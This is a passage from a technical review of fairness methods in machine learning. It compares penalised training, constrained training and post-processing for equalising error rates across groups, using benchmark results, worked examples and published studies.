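| Adult | Sex | 75.2 | 85.4 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | Yes |
| COMPAS | Race | 54.6 | 67.1 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | Yes |
| German Credit | Sex | 70.0 | 75.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | No |
| KDD Census | Sex | 93.7 | 94.9 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | No |
| ACS income | Race | 58.8 | 82.4 | 6.2 ± 0.5 | Yes |
| ACS travel time | Race | 51.5 | 66.5 | 6.5 ± 1.0 | Yes |
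| ACS mobility | Sex | 76.5 | 76.8 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | No |

On Adult, Han and colleagues' unpenalised model had an accuracy of 85.4% and an FNR gap of 0.08. Bechavod and Ligett's unpenalised model had 80.0% and 0.39, and their squared penalty changed these to 78.3% and 0.09. Han and colleagues' model therefore had about the same FNR gap as the penalised model and was seven points more accurate. The two studies used different features and slightly different rows, and only Bechavod and Ligett gave the classifier the protected attribute. Even so, a developer facing a large gap should try better features and a better model before adding a penalty.

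On COMPAS, by contrast, better models hardly improve accuracy. Han and colleagues used a version with 405 columns after preparation, yet their accuracy of 67.1% is no higher than Bechavod and Ligett's with five features.

Small differences in accuracy between papers on these datasets mean little. Han and colleagues compared the accuracies that five earlier papers reported for Adult and German Credit, and found that those for Adult differed by up to 0.17. They attribute this to differences in how researchers prepare and split the data. The absolute penalty lowered accuracy on Adult by 0.024, about a seventh of that gap.

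They also warn that the bias in some popular datasets is too small or too unstable for testing fairness methods. On ACS mobility, for example, the plain model has almost no gap in false negative rates and is only 0.3 points better than a constant classifier, so a penalty could appear to eliminate the gap without reducing accuracy.

The ACS tasks, which use recent US census surveys, come from *Retiring Adult* (2021) by Ding, Hardt and colleagues. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* found that most of the methods it reviewed still relied on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists more than two dozen papers that used COMPAS.

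Han and colleagues' charts of accuracy against fairness measure fairness by demographic parity, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates. They do show that larger penalty weights usually increased fairness, and that on tabular data the fairness measures fluctuated much more than accuracy during training.

### What drives the cost

Different base rates are one reason accuracy falls. Bechavod and Ligett describe a simulated population in which 10% of one group and 90% of the other are truly positive. A second feature matches the true label 80% of the time in both groups. The most accurate rule uses only group membership, flagging everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. It is right 90% of the time, but the gaps in FPR and FNR are both 1, the largest possible. Classifying by the other feature gives both groups an FPR and an FNR of 0.20, but is only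 80% accurate.

Equalising the error rates therefore lowers accuracy by ten points here, even though the second feature is equally reliable for both groups. Accuracy falls because group membership is a good predictor and the classifier has to stop using it. If it were the only useful feature, the classifier would have nothing left to predict with. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves more generally that, for some populations, no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and also achieve non-trivial accuracy.

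Equalising error rates can lower accuracy even when base rates are the same, if the features predict less well for one group. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, and the only feature is a yes-or-no test that is right for 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, whatever the true label. If the groups are the same size, following the test gives an accuracy of 80%. The FPR and FNR are both 0.10 in group 0 and 0.30 in group 1. Group 1's error rates can't both be reduced using this test, so the most accurate way to equalise the rates between groups is to raise group 0's to 0.30, which lowers overall accuracy to 70%.

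Equal opportunity would reduce accuracy less. The developer could clear a random two ninths of the people the test flags in group 0. That would raise the group's FNR to 0.30 and leave overall accuracy at about 76%.

Zafar and colleagues' simulations show the same effect with trained classifiers. In each of three artificial populations, about half of both groups were truly positive, so base rates played no part. The cost varied with the pattern of the gaps:

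- Where only the FPR differed between groups, closing the gap reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80.
- Where one group had the higher FPR and the other the higher FNR, as in COMPAS, closing both gaps reduced accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75. Constraining either rate was enough to close both.
- Where one group had the higher rate of both errors, closing both gaps reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69. Constraining only the FNR cost three points, but the FPR gap grew from 0.25 to 0.55.

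Penalising differences in error rates lowers accuracy much more when one group is harder to classify than when the groups differ only in their balance of false positives and false negatives. In the second population, letting the classifier use the protected attribute raised its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, because it could treat the groups' scores differently.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier whose departure from equalised odds stays within a given tolerance. The limit depends on the tolerance and on how much the groups differ statistically. They compared it with the results of existing fair classifiers on COMPAS, Adult and a law school dataset, and concluded that the differences between groups can make high accuracy impossible when the tolerance is small, whatever the training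 method.

The penalty weight determines how much of the possible drop in accuracy actually occurs. The first reductions in a gap often lower accuracy the least, because small changes to a classifier that already minimises its loss raise that loss very little. For example, the loss ½(g − 0.2)² used earlier is lowest at a gap of 0.20. Reducing the gap to 0.10 raises the loss by 0.005, and removing the remaining 0.10 raises it by another 0.015.

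Accuracy can also drop all at once. In Bechavod and Ligett's simulated population, if the true gaps in false positive and false negative rates both have weight λ, the error plus penalty is 0.10 + 2λ when classifying by group and 0.20 when classifying by the other feature. Below λ = 0.05 the penalty changes nothing. Just above it, the classifier switches to the other feature and accuracy falls by ten points.

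Khatti and colleagues trained classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on the difference between groups' selection rates (the share of each group that receives a positive decision). On law school data, a heavier penalty did not always produce a smaller difference, which they attribute to the objective becoming harder to minimise as the penalty grows. Their classifiers lost less accuracy with hard constraints than with penalties.

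Combining several fairness constraints can also greatly reduce accuracy. On Adult, one of Khatti and colleagues' constraints gave an accuracy of 81.4% and another gave 84.6%, but the two together gave 75.7%, about what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. These accuracies were measured on the training data, and the constraints concern selection rates rather than error rates. However, a developer who insists on closing both error-rate gaps completely runs a similar risk, as Lohaus and colleagues' results on COMPAS showed.

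### Kidney disease and credit default

Two recent applications report almost no loss of accuracy, and both used data in which positives are rare, which makes plain accuracy a poor measure of performance. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* used the primary care records of 67,901 high-risk American patients to predict whose kidneys would fail in the following year. It penalised any shortfall in the true positive rate for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients relative to the rate for white patients. The predictors did not include race or ethnicity.

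Only 2,817 patients developed kidney failure, so predicting that nobody would is right 95.9% of the time. The unpenalised classifier was slightly less accurate, at 95%, because the researchers deliberately flagged anyone with an estimated risk above 15%. They chose this threshold because missing a patient does more harm than treating one unnecessarily. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how much the penalty worsens predictions.

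| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Average shortfall | Shortfall for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Penalty, best overall result | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, other settings | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Constrained training, looser limit | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

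In the best overall result, the penalty eliminated the shortfall for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, and sensitivity rose by one percentage point. Sensitivity is a better test than accuracy on COMPAS or Adult, because a classifier that predicted no kidney failure would have a sensitivity of zero. Much of the shortfall for Asian patients remained, but only about 100 of them developed kidney failure, so the estimate for this group is uncertain by roughly plus or minus nine percentage points.

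Other settings missed many more patients. One reduced the shortfall for Asian patients to 0.02 but lowered sensitivity from 0.38 to 0.27, equivalent to missing about 300 more of the 2,817 patients. Accuracy stayed at 0.95, so it did not reflect this loss. Constrained training had the highest accuracy in the table and no shortfall for any group, but it found only 14% of the patients who needed help.

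The settings differed in how the search for penalty weights combined accuracy with fairness and how it combined the three groups' shortfalls. The researchers also tested the method on simulated populations of a million people with three overlapping groups. When the search gave accuracy and fairness equal importance and all the groups were of moderate size, the average shortfall fell by eight points and accuracy fell by three. When all the groups were small instead, both fell by seven points.

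Song and colleagues' test on credit records is stronger evidence that the loss of accuracy is small, at least for equal opportunity. Only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. An ordinary support vector machine missed all of them, so it was a constant classifier, with 93.3% accuracy and no gap in error rates between groups. They therefore gave missed defaulters a weight of 0.8 and wrongly flagged borrowers a weight of 0.2.

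With these weights, the average cost per borrower was 0.0401 without a penalty and 0.0399 at λ = 0.9, the weight that almost closed the gap in true positive rates. A classifier that flagged nobody would have a cost of 0.8 × 0.067, or about 0.053. The penalised classifier's cost was about 25% lower, so it did not close the gap by flagging almost nobody. Logistic regression at its best weight left a gap of 0.0051, and its cost was also close to the unpenalised level.

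Song and colleagues chose the best values of λ using the same held-out records on which they report results, so the gap would probably be somewhat larger for new borrowers. Borrowers under 25, the group they wanted to protect, were also only 1.4% of the data, so changing decisions for them cannot change the average cost much, even if it changes the gap a lot.

### Benchmarks and public policy

Recent benchmark results are mixed. Kenfack and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the pretraining of a tabular foundation model, a model designed to work on many different tables. They trained versions with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25. Over a range of these weights, the model was fairer than classical methods such as logistic regression and often at least as accurate. At least one version was also both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, another fair model, which has no adjustable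 penalty weight.

A penalised model that beats logistic regression can be good enough to use, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the penalty removed. A stronger model can lose several points to the penalty and still be more accurate than logistic regression. The loss is the difference in accuracy between the same model trained with and without the penalty.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones while limiting what they reveal about any individual. The two methods that imposed fairness during training reduced disparities only modestly, and one did so unreliably. They largely preserved accuracy, partly because they changed so little.

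In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), fairness constraints usually reduced accuracy but sometimes improved it, including on the Adult dataset. The paper suggests that removing bias improved the model. A constraint only rules out options, so it cannot raise the accuracy of the best possible classifier. But it can improve an imperfect one, for instance by making it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

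The most optimistic evidence comes from public policy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied problems in which an agency must decide who receives limited help. They found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy across several policy areas, and the result held over time and for different amounts of resources and sizes of protected group.

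A scarcity of places may help to explain this. Suppose an agency can help only 500 people and ranks applicants by their estimated chance of needing help. To make its error rates more equal, it replaces 20 people near the cut-off, each with a 40% chance, with 20 people from another group who each have a 38% chance. It can expect to reach 0.4 fewer people in need. The loss stays small as long as the other group has enough people just below the cut-off. It grows if the agency has to go much further down the list, as it would if its data predicted need poorly for that group.

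## Does penalised training achieve equalised odds better than the alternatives?

Equalised odds requires both error-rate gaps to be zero, but penalised training stops reducing them once a further reduction would raise the loss by more than it lowers the penalty. The two main alternatives are constrained training, which keeps the gaps within a limit set in advance, and post-processing, which adjusts the decisions after training. On tabular data, a comparison of 11,000 models favours post-processing, provided that the developer has accurate scores and is allowed to use each person's group when making decisions.

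### Penalty weights and limits

Every classifier that minimises a penalised objective also minimises the loss under some set of limits on the gaps. Suppose training on the true gaps produces a classifier with an FPR gap of 0.04 and an FNR gap of 0.03. Any classifier with a lower loss and gaps no larger than these would also have a lower objective, so none can exist. The developer could therefore have reached an equally good classifier by setting limits of 0.04 and 0.03 in advance.

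The reverse holds only under certain conditions. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the standard result that, in convex problems, a limit has a matching λ, its Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss rises as the limit tightens. With the loss ½(g − 0.2)² used earlier, this rate is 0.10 when the limit on the gap g is 0.10, so an absolute penalty with λ = 0.10 gives the same answer as the limit. The absolute Bechavod-Ligett penalty is convex, so the result applies to it as well. But the limit is then on the difference in average scores, which can be small even when the error rates are far apart.

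True error-rate gaps are not convex, and neither is the loss of a neural network. In such cases a limit may have no matching weight. The table shows three invented classifiers, the only ones that training can reach, with the value of the objective at three weights:

| Classifier | Error | Gap | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
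| C | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Constrained training with a limit of 0.10 on the gap selects B, but penalised training never does, because B beats A only if λ is above 0.3 and beats C only if λ is below 0.1. Instead, it switches from A to C as λ rises past 0.2.

Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point with the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. But when the penalty weight c is below 1, cos x + c·sin x is lowest at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, where cos x is largest. To find out in advance whether a problem has this shape, a developer would need to know how loss trades off against the gap in error rates near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

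Randomising between A and C removes the difficulty. Using A for a random half of people and C for the rest would give an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.10, which is better than B.

### Changing decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues explain post-processing using the axes of an ROC curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The invented classifier from the first section puts group 0 at (0.15, 0.70) and group 1 at (0.30, 0.85). Equalised odds requires the two points to coincide, while equal opportunity requires only that they have the same true positive rate.

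A developer can move a group's point without retraining by overriding some decisions at random. Clearing a random share of the people the classifier flagged moves the point in a straight line towards (0, 0), where nobody is flagged. Flagging a random share of the people it cleared moves the point towards (1, 1). The developer can therefore move each group's point anywhere within a region of the graph, and the best solution for equalised odds is the lowest-error point where the groups' regions overlap.

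For the invented classifier, that point is (0.261, 0.739). To reach it, the developer flags a random 13% of the group 0 members the classifier cleared and clears a random 13% of the group 1 members it flagged. Both groups then have an FPR and an FNR of 26.1%, and accuracy falls from 79% to 73.9%.

This version of the method insists on exact equality, whereas most penalised classifiers leave small gaps. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended it to approximate equality by letting the groups' points differ by up to a chosen amount in each direction. The best points then come from a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For the invented classifier, the results are:

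| Largest gap allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 79.0% |
| 0.10 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 75.6% |
| 0 | 73.9% |

Scores give the developer more options than decisions do, because the developer can move each group's point along its ROC curve. If the two curves cross at a point with acceptable error rates, one fixed threshold per group is enough for equalised odds. If they do not, the developer has to use a point below the curve for the group whose curve is higher. Two thresholds for that group can produce such a point. People above both get a positive decision, people below both get a negative one, and people in between get a positive decision at random with a set probability.

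Adjusting thresholds after training to achieve equalised odds limits every group to the error rates achievable for the group that is harder to predict. The adjustment can also require randomisation, so two people from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions, which a court or a bank might find hard to defend. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, avoids randomisation if the ROC curves are continuous, since a fixed threshold for each group can always equalise those rates.

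Hardt and colleagues also prove that post-processing can be as good as any method of training if the score is the true probability of a positive label, given all the features and the group. In that case, the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds needs only the score and the group. Suppose a fair classifier uses all the features. For each new person, it can be applied instead to the features of someone picked at random with the same score and group. Among people with the same score and group, the features give no further information about the label, so this swap leaves each group's FPR and FNR unchanged. The new rule is therefore exactly as fair and accurate as the original, but uses only the score and the group.

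Learned scores are never perfect, so Hardt and colleagues also bound how much their errors can increase the loss. They compare the share of people above a given threshold under the learned scores with the share under the true probabilities, within each group and true label. If these shares never differ by more than 0.01, post-processing the learned scores gives a loss at most 2√2 × 0.01, or about 0.028, above the best possible.

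### An example against post-processing

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, argue that post-processing can nevertheless fail badly. Their example is the source of Bechavod and Ligett's simulated population, in which group membership predicts the true label better than a second feature does. Out of 1,000 people:

| Group | Feature | Truly positive | Truly negative | Probability of a positive label |
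|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.027 |

The most accurate classifier flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error of 10% and gaps of 1 in both the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a developer tries to correct this using only the classifier's decisions. Everyone within a group has the same decision, so the developer can only clear people at random in group 1 and flag people at random in group 0. Within each group, truly positive and truly negative people then have the same chance of being flagged. Equalised odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups, so the decisions end up unrelated to the labels, with an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the second feature would have equal error rates across the groups and an error of 20%.

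Bechavod and Ligett use the example to argue for addressing fairness during training. They show that a heavy enough penalty makes the classifier follow the second feature. But the penalty is unnecessary if the developer keeps the predicted probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0, the classifier flags the people in each group whose second feature is 1. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 actual negatives in group 1 and 90 of the 450 in group 0, so the FPR is 0.20 in both. It misses 90 of the 450 actual positives in group 1 and 10 of the 50 in group 0, so the FNR is also 0.20 in both.

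| Method | Error | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Post-processing those decisions | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Post-processing the probabilities | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy penalty during training | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The 30 points of extra error come from discarding the scores. Ordinary logistic regression can represent all four probabilities exactly, so a developer who used it would have no reason to start from the decisions alone. Woodworth and colleagues accept that post-processing works for an unrestricted predictor trained with squared loss or any other strictly convex loss. They show that post-processing fails with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, because the best unrestricted predictor for that loss outputs only yes or no.

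Their other example is a more serious problem for post-processing, because it applies even to squared loss. If a linear predictor may use only one feature, the most accurate choice is group membership, with a squared loss of 0.09. Post-processing can then produce only a constant prediction, with a loss of 0.25. Training under a fairness requirement would select the second feature, with a loss of 0.16. A similar problem arises when a regulariser limits the size of the parameters, although the advantage Woodworth and colleagues establish there is tiny in this population, with a loss of at most 0.2425 against 0.25. A hospital that wants a short scorecard, for example, should therefore consider fairness when it chooses the features, because later adjustment cannot restore a feature it left out.

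Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by training with a limit on the gaps, then post-processing with separate data. They prove that if the trained classifier's gaps are at most α, closing them completely adds at most α to the error. Post-processing is worthwhile because a classifier that meets the limit on its training data can exceed it on new people, by an amount that can grow with the model's flexibility. After post-processing, the guarantee on the remaining gap depends only on the amount of data for the rarest combination of group and label. When Bechavod and Ligett post-processed a penalised classifier on COMPAS, accuracy fell by much less than α.

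### The best penalised classifier

If the true probabilities and everyone's group are available, penalised training and post-processing produce the same kind of classifier. The invented population of 2,000 people shows why for equal opportunity. It has 400 actual positives in group 0 and 600 in group 1, and the unpenalised classifier has a higher FNR in group 0. The objective is the share of wrong decisions plus λ times the signed gap FNR₀ − FNR₁, with λ = 0.1.

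Every mistake adds 1/2,000 to the error. Missing a positive case in group 0 also raises that group's FNR by 1/400, which adds 0.1/400 to the penalty, so the miss raises the sum of error and penalty 1.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Missing a positive case in group 1 narrows the FNR gap by 1/600, so it raises the sum only two thirds as much. False positives in both groups raise the sum by the same amount as before.

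The best decision for a person whose probability of being positive is p is to flag them if the expected cost of a miss is higher than the expected cost of a false positive. In group 0 this means 1.5p > 1 − p, or p > 0.4. In group 1 it means 0.67p > 1 − p, or p > 0.6. In general, if P₀ and P₁ are the true positives in each group as shares of the whole population, the thresholds are

group 0: 1 / (2 + λ/P₀)  group 1: 1 / (2 − λ/P₁)

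With P₀ = 0.2 and P₁ = 0.3, they move apart as follows:

| λ | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.3, a missed positive in group 1 adds nothing to the loss, so the best classifier flags only people in that group who are certain to be positive. Signed penalties carry this risk. With an absolute penalty and continuous scores, the thresholds would stop moving once the FNRs were equal, and would then match the two that Hardt and colleagues' method finds for equal opportunity.

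This result is equivalent to one by Menon and Williamson from 2018, which Song and colleagues restate along with a version for classifiers that do not use the group when making decisions. In that version, the group in the formula gives way to a probability. Let w₁ be the chance that a true positive with a given person's features belongs to group 1, and w₀ the chance that they belong to group 0. The threshold for that person is

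1 / (2 − λ(w₁/P₁ − w₀/P₀))

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.57 for someone with w₁ = 0.9 and 0.43 for someone with w₁ = 0.2. A member of group 1 whose features are more typical of group 0 benefits from a lower threshold, while a member of group 0 whose features are more typical of group 1 is disadvantaged by a higher one. Ordinary post-processing does not work this way, because it adjusts each decision according to the person's actual group.

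### Constrained training

A widely used method of constrained training weights errors in the same way. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which some examples count for more than others. With λ = 0.1 in the invented population, people whose true label is positive would have a weight of 1.5 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1, and everyone else would have a weight of 1. If λ were above 0.3, the group 1 weight for true labels that are positive would be negative. The method would then relabel those people as negative and use the absolute value as their weight.

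The developer sets the limits, and an algorithm finds the multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues describe the process as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses the multipliers:

1. Start with equal multipliers for all the limits.
2. Convert the multipliers into a weight and a label for each training example, and train a classifier on them.
3. Measure how far that classifier exceeds or falls below each limit, and raise or lower the multipliers accordingly.
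4. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its average choice so far.

The method keeps all the classifiers from step 2 and picks one at random for each decision. This achieves combinations of error and gap that no single classifier can, such as the mixture of A and C. The method works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. Its main practical advantage over post-processing is that it needs people's groups only during training. It cannot equalise the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and differences in that measure are also hard to penalise.

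A simpler version of the idea fits the usual training of neural networks. After each update to the parameters, or just before it, the program also updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + s × (gap − limit))

where s is a step size. If the gap is 0.15, the limit is 0.05 and s is 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. Once the gap is below the limit, λ starts to fall. With s = 0 the multiplier never changes, and the method becomes ordinary penalised training.

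The gap in this formula can be the true one, because changing λ requires no gradient through the classifier. Cotter and colleagues' 2019 two-player method therefore updates the classifier's parameters using the gradient of a surrogate, but updates the multipliers using the actual error rates. λ keeps rising while the true gap is above its limit, even if the surrogate is small.

### How much easier is a limit to use?

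Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their practical reason is that the penalty weight, λ, has no meaning on its own, so finding a suitable value can take many training runs. They tested this on a small classification task adapted from Cotter and colleagues, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to the 70% target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to it.

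The test makes penalties look harder to use than they are. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found the target. In another of their examples, which limited the number of parameters in a neural network, repeatedly halving the search range found a suitable weight after seven training runs. That many runs would take a long time for a large network but little time for logistic regression. Lohaus and colleagues' SearchFair uses the same kind of search for error-rate gaps.

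Adjustable multipliers can oscillate instead of settling, and small batches make the measured gap noisy. On the problem with cos x and sin x, the simple update does not converge, so Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which adds another setting to tune. With damping, the update found the right answer at every limit they tested. Each run took about 5% longer than penalised training on the classification task and 2% longer on the neural network.

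Their other reason is accountability. If a company promises an FNR gap of at most 0.02, anyone with suitable data can check whether it has kept the promise, and raising the limit to 0.05 is an obvious concession. Lowering λ from 10 to 4 could have the same effect but would look like routine tuning. This is a good reason to publish a limit, whatever the training method. A developer who trains with a penalty can also meet the limit by trying several weights and keeping the most accurate classifier whose gaps on validation data are small enough.

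Khatti and colleagues tested how closely a classifier's decisions follow a limit placed on a surrogate. They required the lower of two groups' selection rates to be at least a set fraction of the higher. With steep surrogates, the achieved fraction closely matched the required one. With an ordinary sigmoid it fell well short, so a hard limit offers little protection if the surrogate is loose. There was no obvious way to convert a limit on the covariance between scores and group into a ratio of selection rates. Their solver was also slow on the Adult data, where a run with their smoothed ramp took more than six hours on average on a laptop, compared with about 11 minutes on the law school data.

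### Why no training method can guarantee the best result

Agarwal and colleagues guarantee the most accurate fair classifier only if each training run finds the best classifier for its weights. Woodworth and colleagues prove that no efficient method can provide a general guarantee of this kind. In the worst case, it takes exponential time to find any classifier whose error-rate gaps are below 1/8 and whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of the lowest achievable by a linear classifier whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. The proof assumes that a well-studied problem about random logical formulas is hard.

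The argument starts from a classification task known to be intractable and uses that task's data for one group. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a classifier with a low loss and nearly equal error rates must also predict well for the first group. An efficient method for training such a classifier would therefore solve the intractable task.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer any one of penalties, constraints and post-processing. A constant classifier has equal error rates, but combining them with a nearly optimal loss is hard. A penalty avoids this difficulty only by minimising an easier objective, and post-processing needs accurate scores, which can be just as hard to learn. The theorem concerns worst-case data, so it does not predict how these methods perform on loan or census records.

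To keep training tractable, Woodworth and colleagues suggest a weaker condition called equalised correlations:

cov(score, group) × var(label) = cov(score, label) × cov(label, group)

For a linear predictor, one relaxed version of equalised odds is a single linear equation, so training stays convex. With squared loss, the best linear predictor that satisfies this condition can be calculated from just the unconstrained predictor's scores and each person's group, so adjusting the scores after training works as well as imposing the condition during training. But the condition guarantees equalised odds for linear predictors only if the features, group and label follow a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when the label is yes or no.

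### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether methods that act before or during training improve on post-processing. They point to two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better only because its model was better. Researchers also compared post-processing held to exactly equal error rates with methods that left some of the gap, which gave those methods an advantage in accuracy.

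Both flaws affect Bechavod and Ligett's comparison on COMPAS. The group thresholds started from a slightly less accurate plain classifier than the squared penalty did, and they left smaller gaps in error rates, so the penalty's 1.6-point lead in accuracy is not a fair measure of its advantage.

To put models on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt introduce "unprocessing". They take a finished model, fair or not, and choose the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This reveals how good its scores are. Their procedure for each dataset was:

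1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data, using 20 methods with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess every model on another 20% of the data, and select the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Post-process that single model on the same 20%, with limits on the gap ranging from zero up to its unprocessed gap in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

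The 20 methods were four standard models (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), alone and combined with five fairness methods. The fairness methods included Agarwal and colleagues' method and a variant that trains one classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers. The data came from five prediction tasks based on the US census survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and from a medical survey of about 49,000 people. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. With the medical survey, this made 11 experiments and 11,000 models in total. They measured the largest gap in FPR or FNR between any two groups.

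In every experiment, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap in error rates between groups, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving its linear program usually took a few seconds, while Agarwal and colleagues' method took at least ten times as long as training the underlying gradient boosting model.

Unprocessing also helps to explain the result. On the income task, models trained with the two best fairness methods had lower accuracy and smaller gaps than ordinary models. After unprocessing, the two sets of models overlapped in both accuracy and gap size. The fairness methods had apparently produced much the same scores as ordinary training and mainly moved the cutoffs between decisions, which group thresholds do directly. Ordinary models hardly changed under unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt prove that if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance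 in every group, the most accurate threshold is the same for all groups, so unprocessing has nothing to correct.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate model on the income and health insurance tasks, but on the other three census tasks with four groups, gradient boosting combined with a fairness method did. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may benefit from using much more computing. A developer who follows their advice should therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates and judge them all by the accuracy of their scores.

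Some of the experiments were easy tests. The best model for predicting who had moved house was 77.0% accurate, probably little better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for this task and for employment had gaps below 0.01 before any correction. The income task was harder, with a gap of 0.38 between four groups and 0.16 between two, and post-processing did just as well there. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide enough that another method could have had a modest advantage.

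Cruz and Hardt did not test the Bechavod-Ligett penalty. The closest method they tested is the grid of multipliers, where each point acts as a fixed penalty weight. The grid has the advantage of using actual decisions instead of average scores. They also left out COMPAS because of problems with how its data were collected, so their results do not overturn the finding that a penalty works well on that dataset. Hardt helped invent post-processing, but the code and every model's results are public, so others can check the comparison.

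The largest limitation is that post-processing used each person's race to make the decision. A lender or court that may not do that cannot use group thresholds. A penalised or constrained classifier can use group data during training and make its decisions without them, so the choice is then between penalties and constraints. For a linear model, it is usually simpler to try a range of penalty weights and check the true gaps. If the gap must stay below a fixed limit, but the available penalised classifiers fall well above or well below it, Agarwal and colleagues' randomised method can reach the combinations in between.

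## Does it work in neural networks?

A penalty can narrow error-rate gaps in a small neural network, but it often fails in one large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Every group's FPR and FNR are then zero on that data, so the penalty has nothing to reduce. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and it may make many more in one group than another.

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tracked the gap in false negative rate (FNR) between men and women while training networks to judge whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph is blond. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and the networks miss blond men far more often than blond women. In a large network, the FNR gap on the training photographs was small at first, because an untrained network guesses, then grew before falling to zero after about 20,000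 training steps. On new photographs, large networks like this one had gaps of more than 40 percentage points.

When base rates differ between groups, a demographic parity penalty remains above zero even for a perfect classifier, whereas a penalty on differences in error rates falls to zero. Success with demographic parity in a large network is therefore weak evidence that an error-rate penalty would work there.

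Soft rates, which use predicted probabilities, only postpone the problem. They can still differ between groups after the network classifies every training example correctly, but cross-entropy keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Once every actual negative in the training data has a probability below 0.01, the soft FPRs of two groups cannot differ by more than 0.01, however large the gap is among new people.

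### MinDiff

Google researchers developed one of the best-known penalties for neural networks while working on a commercial product. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that predicts whether items on an online service break its rules, so a false positive punishes a user who did nothing wrong. Because few users had shared their demographic details, the researchers could use those details in training but not when making decisions, which ruled out setting a different threshold for each group.

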